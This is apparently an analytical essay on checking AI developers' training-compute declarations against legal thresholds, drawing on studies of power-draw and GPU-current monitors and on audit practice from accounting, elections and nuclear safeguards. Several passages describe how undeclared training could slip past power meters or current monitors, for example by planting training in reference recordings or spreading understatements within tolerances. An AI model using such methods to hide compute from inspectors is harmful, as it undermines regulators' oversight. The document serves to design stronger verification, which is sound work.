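In an annex on training compute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers use any estimation method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission explains that precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training has finished. Developers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

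The invented developer's declaration of 8×10^24 FLOP could therefore represent a true total between 5.6×10^24 and 1.04×10^25. The threshold is only 2×10^24 FLOP, or 25%, above the declared figure, so the developer could have crossed it and still have reported an acceptable estimate. The same is true of any declaration above about 7.7×10^24 FLOP.

The 30% margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate. It does not raise the threshold to 1.3×10^25. A developer that knows its total is above 10^25 has to notify the Commission, whatever its earlier estimate was. The margin also does not excuse a deliberate understatement, since a figure the developer knows is too low is not its best judgement. But an inspector who finds a 25% shortfall would struggle to prove it was deliberate unless the developer's documents showed it.

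### What to include in the total

The error margin covers how well a developer counts, not what it counts. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would include only compute that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. The two approaches agree on some items and differ on others:

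| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data with an AI model, if the data stays private | Include, even for samples thrown away | Exclude if other models could reuse the data |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Exclude if they only taught the engineers something | Exclude |
| Training a larger model to teach a smaller one | Exclude | Exclude, but include the work it does as a teacher |
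| Training several models and building a new one from them | Include all of them | In some cases, include only the largest |

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples of training data and keeps the best ten. The developer has to count the compute for all 100, because it could not have found the best ten without generating the rest. Compute spent on a data-generation experiment that fails completely does not count. Discarded samples and failed experiments could be hard to tell apart in a log.

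For the last row, Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into one larger model in which only some parts are active at a time. Adding up the training compute of all ten gives 10^26 FLOP, while counting only the largest component gives 10^25. They prefer the smaller figure because it is more practical, although they recognise that developers could exploit it to hide compute. The choice of counting method alone therefore creates a tenfold difference, as large as the gap they would treat as evidence of non-compliance.

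Their case study of AlphaGo Zero, the system that taught itself the board game Go, has an even larger discrepancy. Choosing each move in a practice game took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A developer that left out the practice games would report less than 1% of the compute. Both rules would count the practice games, but the example shows how much a reported total can depend on one item, which matters now that language models also learn from their own output.

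The Commission also lets developers leave out recomputation, the operations that chips repeat to save memory.

These exclusions make physical checks harder, because a chip uses time and electricity whether or not its work counts under the law. An inspector who measures more compute than the developer declared has to subtract the recomputation, testing and failed experiments before calling the rest an error. Developers could help by listing what they excluded and how much compute each item took. The inspector could then check a sample of that list too, since a developer could label work that went into the model as a failed experiment.

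To reduce this paperwork, Erben and colleagues propose letting developers leave out minor techniques that together account for less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks about them. They chose 20% because it is close to the error that remains after averaging the two estimates, and they argue that errors of this size matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for most models, but a developer with a total just over 10^25 could leave out almost 2×10^24 and declare little more than 8×10^24, about what the hypothetical developer declared.

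### What a power meter cannot rule out

An inspector can look for undeclared work by measuring the chips' power use, but this does not reveal all of it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much could go unnoticed.

The difficulty is that operations do not all take the same amount of energy. The cost depends on the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and other conditions that a meter outside the chip does not measure. The inspector must accept any reading that honest work could have produced, which leaves room for something else. The amount of undeclared work is at most

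[(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × *W* + *E*] / *r*ₘ

Here *W* is the number of declared operations, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and the least energy each could have used. *E* is the uncertainty about overhead, such as the power a chip draws when idle, and *r*ₘ is the least energy an undeclared operation could use. The undeclared work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free on the chips.

Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a fraction, β, which is the largest amount of undeclared work the readings cannot exclude divided by the amount the machine could do in the same period in the declared number format. They assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the declared work took place, which an inspector would have to confirm separately.

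Kimpson and colleagues then measured energy use on Nvidia A100 chips. In the number format they assumed was declared, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the same amount of honest work could use about twice as much energy in one case as in another. The worst-case β was 1.16, a cautious upper bound that may be higher than any real operator could reach. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster number format. In direct tests, they fitted undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity into runs that would have passed the check, so the true worst-case β is between 0.41 and 1.16.

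The inspector can lower the bound with more information or stronger assumptions. The last column applies each value to the invented developer, whose chips could have performed 2.6×10^25 operations in the month:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β | Undeclared FLOP that the readings cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| The power readings and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.0×10^25 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under known conditions | 0.34 | 8.8×10^24 |
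| Also that undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads from the study | 0.071 | 1.8×10^24 |
| Also that the chips were warmed up throughout | 0.059 | 1.5×10^24 |

The invented developer's margin is 2×10^24 FLOP, so only the last two rows would let the inspector conclude that the developer stayed below the threshold. Neither is possible today, because both require re-running the work at the clock speed the developer's chips used, and no method of observing that speed from outside is ready for use. If the inspector doesn't know that speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The third row also depends on an assumption about what a dishonest developer would choose to run, which no instrument can confirm.

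The figures in the last column are rough. Kimpson and colleagues studied one chip model and do not offer a bound for a whole data centre, where many chips share power and cooling. They read the energy from a counter on the chip. A meter on the power supply would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the bound.

Still, the study suggests that inspectors could measure overhead power next, since it accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty in the last row. A trusted measurement would cut β from 0.059 to 0.030. Re-running work on the same model of chip also looks promising, because energy use differed by only 2–3% between chips of the same model. The difference between chip models is probably larger, but the study did not measure it.

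### Recognising declared work by its current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an inspector could recognise undeclared work without estimating its amount. The inspector records a chip's electric current while it does the work its owner has declared, then watches for anything that looks different. Earlier studies instead used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. That software was 97–98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but it caught as little as 43% of some kinds of disguised training that it had not learned from.

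The test used one Nvidia H200 chip and a small language model with 168 million parameters. A probe on the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and the prohibited work was training. The check worked as follows:

1. A statistical model learned what declared work looks like from one set of recordings, and gave each five-second stretch of current a score for how unusual it was.
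2. A second set of recordings of declared work fixed the tolerance. Kimpson set it so that 5% of those stretches scored above it.
3. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches scored too high.

On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Changing the 5% to anything between 1% and 10% made little difference, so in this test the inspector could have kept both false alarms and misses low.

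That may not hold on a larger scale. If each of the invented developer's 10,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the inspector would have more than 800,000 alarms to investigate in a month. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since the estimate comes from a single alarm and nearly all of the 8.8 hours were idle time. The monitor raised no alarms during declared text generation, but it watched less than half an hour of it, which is consistent with a rate of up to six false alarms an hour.

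The check also depends on what its recordings cover. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the tolerance rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working.

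Training in the recordings had a similar effect. The tolerance lets 5% of the second set score too high, so including about 5% training in that set was enough to hide one of the test runs completely. This is a serious weakness because the operator controls the chip while the inspector records it.

Kimpson draws several lessons for inspectors:

- **Witness the recordings.** The inspector needs to be sure that the operator is doing only the declared work at the time.
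- **Record on several days.** A short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.
- **Test the monitor with known training.** The working monitor flagged all of it, while the one that missed the 188 episodes flagged 0.17%. The test work should resemble declared work as closely as possible, because a damaged monitor may still catch the obvious cases.
- **Treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.** It shows that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent change of plan. Nuclear inspectors treat anomalies in the same way.

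For a compute report, the method could show that a chip listed as serving customers was doing something else, but not how many operations were missing from the total. It has not been tested on the large groups of chips that train frontier models, or against an operator who adapts to the monitor.

### Materiality and small errors near a threshold

Accountants call an error in a company's accounts material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Many companies and auditors start with a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5%, often measured against profit, is immaterial.

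In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99), issued in 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, accepted the 5% rule as a first step but warned against relying on any percentage alone. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it earns 98 cents. If it reports $1.00, the error is only about 2%, but it conceals that the company fell short. SAB 99 lists this as one reason a small error may be material. A small error may also turn a loss into a profit, hide an unlawful transaction, or affect whether the company complies with regulations or loan terms.

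The point about regulations also applies to compute. A developer that used 1.02×10^25 FLOP and declared 9.9×10^24 has understated its total by 3%. That is below the accountants' 5% and well below the Commission's 30%, but it would free the developer from notifying the Commission and from all the duties that follow. A developer that used 5×10^25 and declared 4×10^25 has made a 20% error that changes none of those duties. An authority should therefore compare an error with the distance to the threshold rather than with the total.

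No current method can reliably measure a 3% difference in training compute. The authority could account for this by comparing the top of the developer's stated range, instead of the middle, with the threshold. A developer that declared 8×10^24 FLOP, give or take 30%, would have to notify the Commission, because its total might be 1.04×10^25. A developer that could show its estimate was accurate to 5% would not have to notify until it declared about 9.5×10^24. This would catch some models that are below the threshold, but it would reward developers for measuring carefully. It would not stop a developer from lying about both the total and the range.

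SAB 99 also distinguishes between items that a company can measure precisely and those it can only estimate. A developer should know almost exactly how many tokens it trained on, so a 10% error in that count is more suspicious than a 10% error in average utilisation. The inspector can also check whether the errors lean in one direction. If every doubtful assumption lowers the total, or if the developer reports 31% utilisation to the regulator and 39% to its investors, the developer is probably not giving its best judgement. The SEC staff similarly warned that even an immaterial misstatement can be unlawful if a company makes it deliberately.

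The same reasoning applies to dates in incident reports. In California, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March and reports it on 18 March has missed the 15-day deadline. If it gives the discovery date as 3 March, the two-day error makes the report appear to meet the deadline.

Under SAB 99, companies should consider their misstatements both individually and together, because errors that are each too small to matter can be material when added up.

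## Errors spread thinly over many reports

A distributed error consists of many errors that are each too small to trigger a check but together are large enough to matter. A developer could slightly understate the compute used in each of a thousand training jobs and cross a legal threshold without any one job looking wrong. Random sampling handles this better than one might expect, but its weak point is the tolerance the inspector allows on each check.

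### The same missing compute, hidden in three ways

The hypothetical developer declared 1,000 jobs of 8×10^21 FLOP each and left out 2×10^24 FLOP, so its true total is 10^25 FLOP. It could hide the omitted compute in one job, divide it among 100 jobs or add a little to every job. Suppose an inspector draws 60 jobs at random from the developer's list, measures them accurately and fails any job that used over 30% more compute than declared.

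| Where the missing compute is | True size of each affected job | Chance that the sample includes an affected job | Chance that a job fails the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one job | 251 times the declared size | 6% | 6% |
| In 100 jobs | 3.5 times | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| In all 1,000 jobs | 1.25 times | 100% | 0% |

The inspector will usually miss the single job when sampling from listed jobs, but hiding that much compute in one place leaves other traces. The job would account for a fifth of the chips' busy hours that month, so if the inspector sampled busy chip-hours instead, 11 draws would have a 91% chance of hitting it.

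When the developer spreads an error evenly over all 1,000 jobs, a random sample hits it more easily, but the error in each job is small enough to fall within the inspector's tolerance. Every job in a sample of 60 is wrong, yet all 60 pass. A larger sample cannot help, because all 1,000 would pass if the inspector measured them. Triggers that respond to one job at a time fail for the same reason.

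A developer that keeps every job within the tolerance can hide at most the tolerance multiplied by its declared total. At 30%, the invented developer could hide 2.4×10^24 FLOP, which is more than its margin. At 20%, it could hide only 1.6×10^24 and would stay below the threshold. A tolerance on single jobs therefore protects the threshold only if it is smaller than the margin divided by the declared total. That ratio is 25% for a declaration of 8×10^24 FLOP, but 5% for 9.5×10^24 and 2% for 9.8×10^24, and no current method can measure training compute that precisely. A developer that declared 5×10^24 could reach only 6.5×10^24 without failing a check, so spreading errors thinly is mainly a danger when the declared total is close to the threshold.

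### Small miscounts in many precincts

Election auditors have the same problem. McCarthy and colleagues imagine a race with 500 precincts of 500 voters each, in which the reported result is 60% to 40%. The machines would have to give at least 25,000 of the loser's votes to the winner to change the outcome. If those votes were spread evenly, at 50 per precinct, auditors would notice the error in the first precinct they counted, because 50 votes is a tenth of the precinct's total. Errors confined to a few precincts are the hardest for a random sample to find.

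McCarthy and colleagues write in a footnote that a much smaller miscount, of one or two votes in a precinct, may not matter if hand and machine counts normally differ by that much and the errors do not disproportionately favour the same candidate across precincts.

The condition about favouring one candidate is essential in a close race. If the machines switched two votes in each of the 500 precincts, the lead would change by 2,000 votes, or 0.8% of the total. That could reverse a close result, although auditors would see only a normal discrepancy in each precinct. They can catch it by checking which candidate the errors favour. If small errors are equally likely to favour either candidate, the chance that at least 45 out of 60 favour the reported winner is about 1 in 15,000. An innocent fault can also favour one side, so such a pattern needs an explanation but does not prove fraud.

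### Testing the average instead of each job

An aggregate test applies a single limit to the sum or average of many discrepancies. For training compute, it could work as follows:

1. The inspector draws *n* jobs at random and measures each one.
2. For each job, the inspector records how far the measurement is above or below the declared figure, as a percentage.
3. The inspector averages these percentages, keeping the plus and minus signs.
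4. The inspector compares the average with its standard error, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual discrepancies.

Honest errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out, while a consistent understatement remains.

The test works even if single measurements are poor. If their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 30%, about one honest job in six would fail a 30% tolerance. The inspector could reduce the chance of any failure among 60 honest jobs to 8% by widening the tolerance to 90%. But if the developer had understated every job, 60 checks would then produce only about one failure on average, too few to reliably distinguish that developer from an honest one.

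The average of the same 60 measurements has a standard error of 30%/√60, or 3.9%. If every job is 25% larger than declared, the average should be more than six standard errors above zero. If the inspector investigates whenever the average is above 10%, an honest developer would have about a one-in-200 chance of being investigated, and the developer that spread its error evenly would have about a one-in-18,000 chance of escaping investigation.

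As in a risk-limiting audit, the authority can choose the sample size according to the margin. Let *m* be the margin as a share of the declared total. For a 5% chance of clearing a developer whose true total is 10^25 FLOP, and a 90% chance of clearing one whose declaration is exactly right, the number of checks is

*n* ≥ (2.93 × *s*/*m*)²

With a standard deviation of 30%, the formula gives these figures:

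| Declared total | Margin as a share of the declaration | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8×10^24 FLOP | 25% | 13 |
| 9×10^24 FLOP | 11% | 63 |
| 9.5×10^24 FLOP | 5.3% | 279 |
| 9.8×10^24 FLOP | 2.0% | about 1,850 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of checks, as it does in ballot polling. The last row requires more checks than the invented developer has jobs, so the inspector would have to sample smaller units, such as chip-hours. The formula also assumes that the understatement is about the same in every job. If it varies, the inspector needs a larger sample.

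The average cannot replace checks of single jobs. If the developer hid everything in one job, 60 random draws would still miss that job 94% of the time, and the average would look normal. If it spread the same amount over 100 jobs, the average would exceed 10% about 94% of the time, but checking each sampled job would almost certainly find one that was 3.5 times its declared size. An inspector can run both tests on the same measurements with almost no extra work.

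Real jobs vary in size, so the inspector should add up the missing operations instead of averaging the percentages. A 25% error in the largest job could outweigh every other error in the sample.

An authority can also run the test across developers. Suppose 30 of them each file one report, and the authority checks each report with the same 30% error. The average discrepancy has a standard error of 5.5%, so if the whole industry understated its compute by 20%, the pattern would be clear. No single check would be precise enough to show which developers were responsible. But if they all made the same generous assumption, the authority could issue clearer instructions without accusing anyone.

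### Errors that every check shares

Averaging reduces only errors that differ from one check to the next. If the inspector's power meter reads 10% low on every job, the average of a thousand readings is still 10% low. A wrong assumption about a chip's top speed or energy use has the same effect.

Let *b* be the standard deviation of the error that all the checks share. The standard error of the average is then

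√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

If *b* is 15% and *s* is 30%, the standard error is 34% for one check, 15.5% for 60 and 15.0% for 1,000. A 25% understatement would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero after 60 checks and hardly more after 1,000, so even with 1,000 checks the inspector could easily accuse an honest developer or clear a dishonest one.

Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in its safeguards glossary that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring standards, which are samples of known content, and then correct for it, though some unknown bias remains. An AI inspector could similarly run jobs of known size on the developer's chips and see how far off the instruments are.

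A shared error is worst when the developer and the inspector both make it, because their figures will then match. For example, if both used the simple parameter-based formula for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both estimates would be about 6% too low. At least some checks should therefore use a method that does not share the developer's assumptions, such as a calculation from chip-hours.

### A running total of accepted discrepancies

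An inspector who checks jobs as they happen can also limit the total discrepancy that passes inspection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a different problem. A company promises to add random noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in its data, and a regulator wants proof that it did. Ordinary AI chips do most of the computation, while a protected processor secretly selects some training steps and recomputes them.

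The two kinds of hardware round numbers differently, so their results differ slightly even when the company is honest. Any fixed tolerance for these differences lets a dishonest company alter each step by a little less than the limit. Over a long training run, the small changes could add up to a large one.

Ge and colleagues therefore adopt the principle that "no accepted deviation is free". When a checked step shows a small discrepancy, the processor accepts the step but adds the discrepancy to a running total, and it stops the training if the total exceeds a fixed budget. When a discrepancy is larger, the processor recomputes the step more precisely. It can still accept the step, but it counts how often this happens and stops the training after too many cases. The company must submit each result before it can know whether the processor will check it, so the budget also gives a probable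 limit on the total discrepancy in the unchecked steps.

A compute inspector could keep a similar account but would need to handle honest errors differently. Ge and colleagues add up the sizes of the discrepancies regardless of direction, so even an honest company uses up some of its budget, and a longer run needs a larger budget. The compute inspector could instead subtract overstatements from understatements. An honest developer's total would then tend to stay small relative to the amount of work checked, if the measurements had no shared bias.

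The authority could instead ask an operator to account for all its chips' capacity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator's main argument would then be that too few unverified operations remain to carry out a violation. For the invented developer, the remainder would have to be below 2×10^24 FLOP, including any compute that could be hidden within the tolerances. If the inspector verified all 1,000 jobs to within 30%, up to 2.4×10^24 FLOP could still be hidden in them.

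Checking servers separately can also miss an implausible combination of declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives an example with two servers and two kinds of work, A and B. In a given period, the first server can perform 100 operations of A or 200 of B, and the second can perform 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, each plausible on its own. It actually runs B on the first server and A on the second, performing 400 operations, half of them undeclared. An inspector who looked at both servers together would ask why the operator had assigned the work so inefficiently. The proposed remedy is to require operators to declare a roughly efficient combination of work across their servers.

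The same study suggests partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a party cannot avoid punishment for a serious violation by splitting it into many doubtful ones. For example, if each ambiguous finding cost a tenth of the full fine, ten would cost as much as one proven violation. This could deter a developer that planned to stay just inside every tolerance. It would also punish honest developers for poor measurements, so an authority would need good evidence that its own instruments had not caused the discrepancies.

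### Aggregation risk in group audits

Financial auditors face distributed errors when they audit a corporate group with many subsidiaries. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for such audits, *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), calls this problem aggregation risk, the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed the amount that matters for the whole group. This risk generally rises with the number of parts that auditors examine separately.

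Suppose an error of $10 million would matter to investors in a group with ten subsidiaries. If each subsidiary's auditor looked only for errors above $10 million, every subsidiary could overstate its profit by $9 million and still pass its audit. The group's reported profit would then be $90 million too high.

The IAASB requires the lead auditor to plan the work at each part of a group using a lower error limit than the one for the whole group. This limit should usually be lower when the group has more parts. The parts' limits may still add up to more than the group's limit, and the IAASB leaves the exact amounts to the auditor's judgement. Letting them add up to more makes sense if errors in different parts of the group partly cancel out, but it offers less protection if head office tells every part to err in the same direction.

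Auditors of a group's parts must also report small errors to the lead auditor. The lead auditor sets the reporting threshold, which cannot be higher than an amount that is clearly trivial for the group, and then considers the combined effect of all uncorrected errors on the group's accounts. A local auditor must therefore report any error above the threshold, even if it is too small to matter locally.

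An AI authority could adopt both rules by having inspectors use tolerances smaller than the developer's overall margin allows and record every measured discrepancy, including those that passed. If inspectors recorded only "pass" or "fail", the authority could not test the discrepancies in aggregate, because 1,000 passes would look the same whether the reported figures were accurate or all 25% too low.

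### Errors carried from one year to the next

Errors can also build up over time. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. Each year it decides that $20 is too little to matter. By the end of the fifth year, the liability in its accounts is $100 too high.

Companies had two ways to measure such an error. The "rollover" method counts only the amount that arose in the current year, here $20. The "iron curtain" method counts the total error in the accounts at the end of the year, here $100. Under the rollover method, small errors can pile up for years. The SEC staff knew of companies where an error had grown so large that correcting it would have seriously distorted a single year's income, and some concluded they should leave it in the accounts forever.

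The iron curtain method has a weakness too. If the company in the example corrected the whole liability in the fifth year, its year-end accounts would be right, but that year's expenses would be $80 too low because of the earlier errors. Under the iron curtain method, this would not count as an error.

The staff therefore told companies to measure errors both ways and adjust their accounts if either figure was material. In another of their examples, the current-year figure is the larger one. A company recorded $110 of this year's revenue in last year's accounts and $50 of next year's revenue in this year's accounts. The year-end error is $50, but this year's revenue is $60 too low because it omits $110 and wrongly includes only $50.

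A developer that keeps training the same model could accumulate a compute error the same way. Suppose it adds five rounds of training and understates each by 4×10^23 FLOP. An inspector who checked only the latest round would miss most of the total understatement of 2×10^24 FLOP, which is the invented developer's entire margin. The total matters for the threshold, but the latest round also matters because a developer might correct an old understatement while making a new one.

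### Deposits split below a reporting threshold

The Bank Secrecy Act has long required American banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $45,000 in cash could try to avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000.

The rules deal with this partly by adding deposits together. If a bank knows that the same person made all five deposits on one business day, it has to treat them as a single transaction of $45,000. This does not work if the person makes one deposit a day for five days, so the law also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, regardless of where the money came from.

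Both rules would be useful for compute, but each has a weakness. To add up training runs, an authority has to know which runs belong together and over what period to count them. A developer that knew the period could spread its runs over a longer one. A ban on deliberate splitting doesn't depend on a counting period, but the authority would have to prove why the developer split the work. Developers often have good engineering reasons to train in stages, so the number of runs alone would prove little.

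### Small defects and slow diversion in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors plan separately for large and small discrepancies. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of defect in a container or other item. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction is missing. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

The distinction affects the sample size. The IAEA calculates it with a close approximation of the detection formula, solved for the number of items to check:

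*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

*N* is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of defective items needed to remove the amount inspectors are looking for. For plutonium, that amount is usually 8 kg, which the IAEA calls a significant quantity because it might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

Take an invented store with 1,000 containers of 2 kg each and a 10% chance of missing the diversion. A thief could remove the same 8 kg in several ways:

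| Taken from each affected container | Containers affected | Containers to check | Discrepancy the instrument must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 kg | 4 | 438 | 100% |
| 0.5 kg | 16 | 135 | 25% |
| 20 g | 400 | 6 | 1% |

The smaller the theft from each container, the fewer containers the inspector has to check, but the more precise the instrument has to be. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among methods suited to gross, partial and bias defects. An inspector of AI compute reports could likewise use a quick test on many jobs to find gross errors, and an expensive, precise measurement on a few to find a small understatement spread evenly across all jobs.

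The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to one. Inspectors can detect an abrupt diversion by checking the stock between its regular counts. To find a slow one, they can examine the material balance for a whole period:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

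This figure is rarely zero in a plant that processes material in bulk, even if nobody has taken anything, because the measurements are uncertain. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing. A hypothetical plant that handles 800 kg a year would therefore have a standard deviation of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If someone removed 8 kg in a year, the shortfall would look normal.

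Inspectors can add up the unaccounted material over several periods. If someone removed 8 kg every year and each year's measurement errors were independent, the expected shortfall after nine years would be 72 kg, with a standard deviation of 24 kg. A gap of three standard deviations would be hard to dismiss, but the thief would already have nine significant quantities. Adding up years of compute records could also expose a small, steady understatement, though perhaps only long after the developer had released the model. If the 1% uncertainty came from a permanent bias in the instruments, the total error would grow as fast as the total stolen, and the shortfall would never stand out.

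Nuclear operators can also hide a loss by changing other entries in the balance. If inspectors do not verify how much material an operator discarded as waste, the operator can overstate that amount until nothing seems to be missing. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners", where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The items that developers may leave out of a compute total, such as failed experiments, could be used the same way, so an aggregate test needs to cover them too.

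### Runs, modifications and incidents that belong together

An authority can add up small amounts only if it knows which ones to combine. The European Commission counts the compute used for every model that a developer merges into a new one, but an inspector with five separate reports of 4×10^24 FLOP might not know that they led to the same model, with a total of 2×10^25 FLOP. A useful manifest would record which earlier models and generated data each run used. The inspector could then pick a finished model and trace its compute backwards.

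Modifications raise a similar problem over time. If a model starts at 7×10^24 FLOP and receives four further rounds of training at 10^24 each, it ends at 1.1×10^25, although each round is only a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. If different companies carried out the rounds, none of them might know the total, so the count would have to follow the model from one company to the next. The law would also have to say whether a running count includes routine updates, because a model at 9×10^24 FLOP that received updates of 10^23 a month would reach the threshold in ten months, even if the updates barely improved it.

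For incidents, the authority needs to group reports by cause. A fault in one widely used model might produce hundreds of small losses at different companies, none serious enough to require a report. Together, the losses could amount to a grave incident without anyone noticing. Under a law that covers only critical incidents, the authority would have no reports of these losses to group. It would need at least a brief record of minor incidents, with the model version and suspected cause.

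With such records, the authority could look for unusual clusters. If a certain kind of fault normally produces two minor reports a month, eight or more would occur by chance about once in 900 months if the incidents were independent. The authority should choose the groups and time periods before it looks at the data, because it could otherwise keep regrouping the reports until a cluster appeared. Frequent testing also increases the chance of a false alarm. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least one in 46% of years, so the authority would need a stricter monthly limit or a running statistic designed for repeated checks.

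## Reviews that stop at a border

A large AI training run may be spread across several countries, and an authority can add up small errors only if it can see all the parts. A jurisdiction-bound review stops at the edge of one authority's territory or legal power. The authority faces separate limits on what it may demand, what it can physically inspect and what it may share.

An authority's power to demand information usually extends further than its power to inspect sites or share what it learns. The European Commission can ask any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU for its training compute, wherever the training took place. Inspection powers normally end at the border, so the Commission cannot send someone into a machine room in another country without that country's consent. Sharing can be even more restricted, because rules on trade secrets or national security may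 forbid an authority to show a developer's figures to authorities in neighbouring countries, even if it has checked them thoroughly. A wider right to demand documents would not remove the limits on inspection or sharing.

### County samples and statewide samples

In the United States, local officials run elections, but a contest for president or governor covers a whole state. Many audit laws nevertheless have each county audit its own ballots separately. California has each county hand count 1% of its precincts, which came to about 178,000 ballots in 2020. Lindeman and Stark calculated that a statewide sample for California's 2008 presidential contest would need only about 97 ballots. Roughly 24 would come from Los Angeles County, which cast almost a quarter of the vote, and perhaps one from the 14 smallest counties combined.

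The statewide sample tests who won the state and is poor at testing anything else. Those 14 counties cast less than 1% of the ballots, so there is at least a 38% chance that the sample would include none of theirs. A faulty scanner in one of them would probably go undetected, although it could not have changed a result as lopsided as that one. County samples guarantee that someone checks every county's machines.

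Sampling by county can also leave the largest counties with the smallest share of ballots checked. North Carolina draws two groups of ballots in each of its 100 counties, whatever the county's size. In *Don't just trust, always verify*, Greenhalgh and Jefferson (2025) reviewed audits in seven closely contested states for the advocacy group Free Speech For People. By their figures, North Carolina officials hand counted about 4.6% of the state's ballots in 2024, but only 0.2% of those in Mecklenburg County, the largest. An AI authority that checked the same number of records at every data centre would likewise check the smallest share at the centres with the most records.

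### Why local passes do not add up

Suppose ten counties each count 100,000 ballots, and the reported winner leads by 10,000 votes overall. A fault that switched one vote in 200 in every county, 5,000 in total, would wipe out that lead. A county that checked 100 random ballots would have a 61% chance of finding no switched votes, and a county that found one might dismiss it as a stray error. The ten samples together would contain five switched votes on average and have a 99% chance of containing at least one, but nobody would see the pattern unless someone combined them.

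The counties would also be using the wrong margin. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, point out that margins and risk limits apply to the whole contest. A county where the winner leads by 30 points can confirm who came first there with a tiny sample, but that sample would not rule out 500 switched votes.

In Arizona, escalation is local too. If a county's hand counts keep disagreeing with its machine counts, it must eventually count every ballot by hand, but Greenhalgh and Jefferson explain that the expanded count does not extend to other counties. In a statewide contest, the hand count can replace the machine result only if every county finds enough discrepancies to require a full count. Errors just below the limit in every county would not lead to a full count anywhere. In 2024, two counties held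 no audit because the local party chairs had not appointed people to do the counting.

### Combining samples from different places

Auditors can combine local samples if they plan to do so. Ottoboni and colleagues treat each county, or group of counties, as a stratum, meaning a part of the whole that auditors sample independently. The reported winner really lost if the overstatements in all the strata add up to at least the reported lead. Nobody knows how such an error would divide among the strata, so the method tests every possibility:

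1. Choose a way to divide the lead among the strata. With two strata and a lead of 10,000 votes, it might be 5,000 and 5,000, or 9,000 and 1,000.
2. For each stratum, calculate a P-value, which is the chance of getting a sample at least as reassuring as the actual one if the stratum hid its full share of the error.
3. Combine the P-values by adding up their natural logarithms, multiplying by −2 and comparing the result with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each stratum.
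4. Repeat this for every possible division. The audit can stop only if the highest combined P-value is below the risk limit.

If two strata have P-values of 15% and 12% for some division, neither meets a 10% risk limit alone, but the combined P-value is 9%. Each stratum can use any kind of audit its equipment allows. This mattered in Colorado, where counties with about 98% of active voters could compare individual ballots with the machine's readings of them and the rest could not.

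*Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) describes a simpler approach, in which officials divide the tolerable error and the risk limit among the strata beforehand. This is easier to explain, but dividing them poorly can create a lot of extra work.

Auditors can pool evidence from separate contests. Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, show how to confirm that a party won a majority in parliament without confirming every seat. India's lower house has 543 seats, so a majority is 272. If a party reportedly won 300, it lacks a majority only if at least 29 of those results are wrong. The auditors keep a running statistic for each seat and multiply the 29 smallest together. At a 10% risk limit, the product must reach 10, which it does if each of the 29 statistics is 1.09. Confirming a single seat on its own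 would require a statistic of 10.

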